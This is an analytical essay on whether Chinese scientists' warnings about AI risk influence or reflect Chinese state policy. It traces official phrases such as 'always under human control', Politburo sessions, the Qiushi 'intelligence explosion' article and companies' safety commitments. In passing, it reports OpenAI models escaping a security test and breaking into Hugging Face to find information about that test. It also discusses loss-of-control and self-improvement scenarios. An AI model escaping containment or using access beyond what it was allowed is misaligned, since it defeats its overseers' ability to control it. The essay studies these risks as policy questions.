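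Advocates of stronger controls, by contrast, select Chinese warnings. MIRI, an American group that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, collects several in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). One is by Zeng Yi, who signed the first three dialogue statements and worries that people have given a superintelligence no practical reason to protect them. Such a collection can show that these views exist in China, but not that they are common.

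Foreign coverage is also uneven among the scientists who do worry about AI. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* picks Huang Tiejun of BAAI, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab and Zhang Bo of Tsinghua because they are among the most vocal on safety but have had less attention in the Western media than some others. Huang signed the Beijing statement and Zhou attended the Shanghai dialogue, so anyone who followed the dialogues closely would know their names. Zhang signed none of the first three statements, though he helped found the field of AI in China and told a Chinese internet conference in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines with only rudimentary intelligence.

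## Do the scientists' warnings reflect state policy?

People who ask whether Yao and his colleagues speak for the Chinese state may want to know whether the scientists influence policy, whether the state uses them to represent China abroad, or whether they worry more about AI than the government does. The answers can differ, because a government can send a scientist to meetings abroad without taking his advice at home, or take only some of his advice.

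Influence is the hardest of these to show, because analysts would need to identify a decision that officials would have made differently without the scientists, and Chinese leaders rarely say who persuaded them.

### The case for influence

Sheehan argued in August 2024 that senior academics in China often have more influence on policy than their American peers. They fill the government's advisory bodies, and officials consult them on new rules, while business leaders do less to shape public debate. He thought Yao's word carried "significant weight in academic and policy circles". He also noted that official statements on AI safety became clearer and stronger after many leading scientists issued warnings.

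*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* similarly argues that a "world of ideas" frames and shapes Chinese policy before it is settled. The paper takes that phrase from Sheehan, so the argument is not an independent finding.

The clearest link between a scientist and the top leadership involves Wen Gao, not Yao. The Politburo holds "collective study sessions" on subjects its members want to understand, and Gao led the one on AI in 2018. He published his paper on catastrophic self-improvement three years later, so the session is evidence that he had access to the leaders, but not that they heard that warning.

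In *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, an interview for the China Media Project, Alex Colville (2024) asked Sheehan what senior Party leaders understood about AI. "The answer is we don't really know," Sheehan replied. He had not seen Yao's name in connection with a Politburo study session, though he would not have been surprised to learn that Yao spoke at that level. He said "we have to infer" whether Yao's warnings reached the leadership. When he discussed whom officials listen to, he also named the heads of BAAI and Shanghai AI Lab, but he did not mention Qi Zhi.

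Xi Jinping, China's president and the Party's general secretary, wrote to Yao in 2024. Singer and colleagues say the public letter praised his scientific work, and Sheehan says it congratulated him on 20 years of working in China. Neither reports that Xi mentioned the dangers of AI. The letter was a reply to Yao, according to the official headline, which identifies him as a Tsinghua professor and does not mention his post at Qi Zhi.

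The letter is good evidence of Yao's standing. Xi would be unlikely to publicly praise a scientist whose opinions he found harmful, and Yao had been talking about AI safety for about four years. That July, Yao told WAIC that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". But it is much easier to tolerate a respected scientist's warnings than to act on them.

### "Always under human control"

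One phrase in official documents, a call to keep AI "always under human control", looks like a success for the scientists. The science ministry's expert committee included it in six ethical norms for AI published in September 2021. Sheehan describes the norms as soft law from a single ministry, which did not necessarily represent the leadership's views. In October 2023 Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's principles for international governance, which contains almost the same phrase.

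The scientists at the first IDAIS meeting are unlikely to have shaped the wording of Xi's initiative. Tsinghua AIR notes that the meeting took place in October 2023, the same month as the initiative. But Xi introduced the initiative a few weeks before the British AI summit, and the scientists met near Oxford at about the time of the summit. The initiative's wording was also already two years old.

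A better argument for influence is that someone from the same small circle helped put the phrase into an official document. Xue Lan chaired the committee that produced the norms, and later wrote the paper on extreme risks with Yao and signed two of the first three IDAIS statements.

It is still unclear how the wording reached Xi. His staff may have copied it from the norms, or picked it up from the international debate, where keeping control of AI was already a central concern. An official may also have suggested it to the committee in 2021, in which case the scholars were repeating the state's language. The sequence of dates fits all three explanations. The question is harder to settle because Xue is an academic who also advises the State Council, China's cabinet.

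An analyst could choose between these explanations with drafts of the documents or interviews with their writers. More distinctive shared wording would also help. If Xi had called for a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without human approval, as the Beijing dialogue did, it would be much easier to believe that he got the idea from the scientists.

"Human control" is so general that people with different worries can agree on it. It could mean a reliable way to shut down a runaway system, a person who approves each military strike, or political control. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, describes China's AI race as inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control, and an official with that priority could use the phrase without thinking much about extinction.

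The phrase has since become common, but its repetition is weak evidence of wider agreement. Xi used it again at WAIC in July 2026. A week later, Zhong Yan copied Xi's sentence almost word for word in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. In December, Zhang Hongshi quoted it in the People's Daily, in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026). Zhang heads a provincial academy of social sciences, and officials in such posts are expected to repeat what Xi says.

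### From the Third Plenum to Xi's 2026 speeches

The Third Plenum is a meeting, held about every five years, at which Party leaders set economic and social policy. Its July 2024 decision called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the phrase could in principle have referred to censorship or hacking.

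Sheehan concluded from the sentence's placement that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind. The sentence was in a subsection on public security, after food and drug safety and biosafety, while a separate section dealt with AI-generated content. Later commentaries were less clear. The official explainer mentioned risks to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, but none of the risks that Yao talks about. An official from Jiangsu province came closer to Yao's concerns in the People's Daily, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on controlling large general-purpose models.

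The mention of employment is important because, as Sheehan reports in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, fears of AI replacing workers have "shot up" over two years and, as far as outsiders can tell, extend to high-level officials. When Chinese leaders talk more about the risks of AI, they may well mean unemployment.

In April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI. The official summary referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. This resembles the request for emergency plans that scientists made at the Venice dialogue seven months earlier. Singer and colleagues thought the people behind CnAISDA might be influencing the leadership.

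But the Third Plenum decision had already called for "monitoring, early warning, and risk prevention and control" for biological hazards. The Politburo may simply have applied to AI a routine that Chinese officials use for other disasters. The scientists could still have helped convince officials that AI risks called for the same routine, though nobody has shown that they did.

Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese leaders want both control and growth, and that the balance changes with how they see the country's technology and economy. This explanation gives scientists a much smaller role. It fits 2023 well, when regulators loosened their draft rules on generative AI because the leadership wanted growth after the Covid lockdowns, even though Yao's warnings became more urgent that year. It may also fit 2025, because the Politburo met three months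 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled Western ones, and confident leaders may find it easier to discuss risks.

The theory explains when leaders talk about risk better than it explains which risks they choose to discuss. Economic conditions could have determined when they spoke, while scientists supplied some of what they said.

Xi's language on AI became sharper in 2026. On 8 July he told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", after which Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) described a change in tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". On 17 July he told WAIC that AI was a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), on *Qiushi*'s website, gave three examples of what could make the horse stumble, none of which was loss of control: biased algorithms, people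 who see only one point of view online, and misuse of data.

### Representing China abroad

The evidence for representation is stronger. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions. Sheehan saw a similar motive when China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British summit in 2023. The declaration placed no new requirements on anyone, and Chinese officials had often worried about being excluded from international rule-making. But Sheehan could not tell whether the officials were acting from "genuine concern or simply geopolitical maneuvering".

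Yao is useful to a government with that aim because foreign scientists have known him for decades and he shares many of their worries. Qi Zhi's one documented contribution to CnAISDA, co-hosting its launch in Paris, also fits that aim because it helped present Chinese work on AI safety to foreigners. There is no sign that it changed anything in Beijing.

Other Tsinghua academics do similar work. *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao Qian, 2026), a translation of an article in the American magazine Foreign Policy, argued for practical cooperation in the AI talks Donald Trump and Xi agreed in May to start. Xiao is deputy head of two Tsinghua institutes, one of which co-hosted the Paris launch with Qi Zhi. The article supports talks the Chinese government had already agreed to, so it would be useful to the government even if Xiao wrote it purely from personal conviction.

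Singer and colleagues also provide the best reply to the view that China only wanted a place in international AI discussions. Catastrophic risk was getting less attention when CnAISDA launched. France and India had just announced their own counterparts to an AISI without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". China could have joined the discussions without mentioning catastrophic risk, but CnAISDA's launch document mentioned it explicitly.

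That is some evidence that the scientists are sincere. It is weaker evidence about the government, which risked little by backing a network with no power over Chinese companies. Singer and colleagues similarly believe the experts' concern is authentic, but describe CnAISDA as a "passport to important conversations" for the leadership.

A harsher critic could cite Zhong's article to argue that Chinese warnings are propaganda against the United States. Zhong describes how two OpenAI models escaped from a security test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, to look for information about the test. He blames America's market-led approach and its low attention to safety. Zhong also criticises Europe for regulating too strictly, but does not criticise any Chinese company.

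However, most of the article is hard to explain as propaganda. Zhong explains why a capable system with a badly chosen goal could do great harm without any malice, quotes Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI escapes control completely, and gives the opposing view of the French AI scientist Yann LeCun. A writer who only wanted to embarrass OpenAI could have covered just the break-in. A government can also both fear a danger and use it against a rival.

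Zhong's choice of experts weakens the case for influence, because all of them made their names abroad and the article cites no Chinese scientist. But Hinton gave his estimate at WAIC in 2025, which he attended at Yao's invitation. If Yao did affect what Party writers think about AI, he may have done so partly by bringing Hinton to Shanghai.

### Where the scientists go further than the state

Chinese policy advisers often repeat an old Party saying that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Some scientists openly contradict it. In an interview printed in January, Zeng Yi told the People's Daily (2026) that it would be better to slow down a little and build solid foundations for safety than to rush. He doubted that training AI on people's reactions to its answers, the usual way of teaching it human values, would work for a superintelligence.

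The English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), came out a month later under the subheading "Better slow than sorry". Chinese readers saw the warning first, so it was not meant only for foreigners. Zeng did choose his words with some care, praising Xi's governance initiative and saying that advanced countries had a particular duty not to develop superintelligence blindly.

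The Party's newspaper would not have printed the interview if its editors thought the opinion unacceptable. But Party outlets also publish the opposite opinion. Yang Jianlei wrote in the Party journal *Hongqi Wengao* (*人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, 2026) that AI is a tool of production, and that treating it as a kind of "digital life" could lead to strategic mistakes. Yao's phrase "new species" is the kind of language Yang objects to.

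Yang's main reason is that AI has no consciousness, values or moral responsibility of its own. This is a weak reply to Yao, because a system can get out of control without any of them. Zhong makes this point with a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole planet into paperclips without any wish to hurt anyone.

Another common view in China is that a strong state can manage whatever AI does. In *最该被恐惧的，是手握“致命武器”的人*, a comment piece in the Beijing Youth Daily, Yu Yongjie (2026) argued that Westerners fear AI because they expect rich companies to do as they like with it, while Chinese people trust the state to correct anything that threatens the public. Yu has a point about reckless companies, since a government that can discipline its firms has an advantage. The argument is much less convincing about loss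 of control, because ordering a company to turn off a model is of little use if the company is no longer able to.

Companies' conduct is a better test than newspaper coverage. 01.AI and MiniMax signed the Seoul safety commitments in 2025, joining Zhipu, but AI Frontiers found that October that no Chinese signatory had kept them. Making a statement is easier than keeping a commitment, which largely explains why MIRI's 2026 collection of encouraging Chinese statements leaves a more hopeful impression.

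Compliance was also patchy outside China, so the Chinese companies' failure is weak evidence that they are less sincere than others. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry also drew up a Chinese version of the commitments, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Singer and colleagues count this as a victory for the people who brought the idea from abroad, but nobody has checked whether the companies have done what they signed up to do.

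Participants in the London dialogue wanted the release of dangerous open-weight models to be delayed, but companies have meanwhile moved away from such delays. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the threat that Chinese AI poses to US security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with powerful systems that anyone in the world can download.

Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing statement, which set a red line against AI that improves itself without human approval. In November 2026, the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reported that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". That would not break the red line if people approved each round of training, but it is clearly the kind of work the red line was meant to address.

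### The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion"

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* published a warning that sounded much more like Yao's. According to jacquesthibs, the article described an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

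Gao and his colleagues had used the same idea in their 2021 paper, five years before it appeared in the Party's main theory journal. One would expect this if the scientists had influence, but by then officials had many other reasons to take the idea seriously. OpenAI's models had escaped from their test in July, and Chinese companies were openly discussing AI that improves itself, which Tencent's chief AI scientist called "a very plain idea".

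Some readers think the article reflects the leadership's view, because *Qiushi* belongs to the Party and its editors would hardly print a warning about human survival by accident. Others take it as the journal's own view, with no change of policy behind it. Four months earlier, *Qiushi* had published a calmer commentary, *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always be a tool for people"), under the pen name Wen Ping (2026). Together with Yang's article from June, this commentary suggests that the Party still allows a fairly wide range of opinion on how dangerous AI is.

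The translation is also disputed, because some Chinese readers take the key term to mean a looser "intelligence burst". That reading would weaken the link to Gao's theory of self-improvement, but the threat to human survival would remain.

*Qiushi* may have published the article to prepare Party members for an agreement with the United States. Xi met Trump in Shenzhen three days after it came out, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to do "joint guardrails" for AI. The Chinese record of the meeting is short and has too little detail to settle the question.

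Even if the *Qiushi* article does reflect the leadership's views, it describes the danger the scientists warn about but does not call for a slowdown, as they do. Zhang's *People's Daily* article, published two weeks later, was more practical and less alarming. It listed loss of control among the risks of AI and proposed audits, constant monitoring and human backup for high-risk systems, but did not mention an intelligence explosion or a threat to human survival. This suggests that *Qiushi*'s warning was not yet the official line, since Zhang had repeated Xi's words about human control at length and would probably have repeated the warning too.
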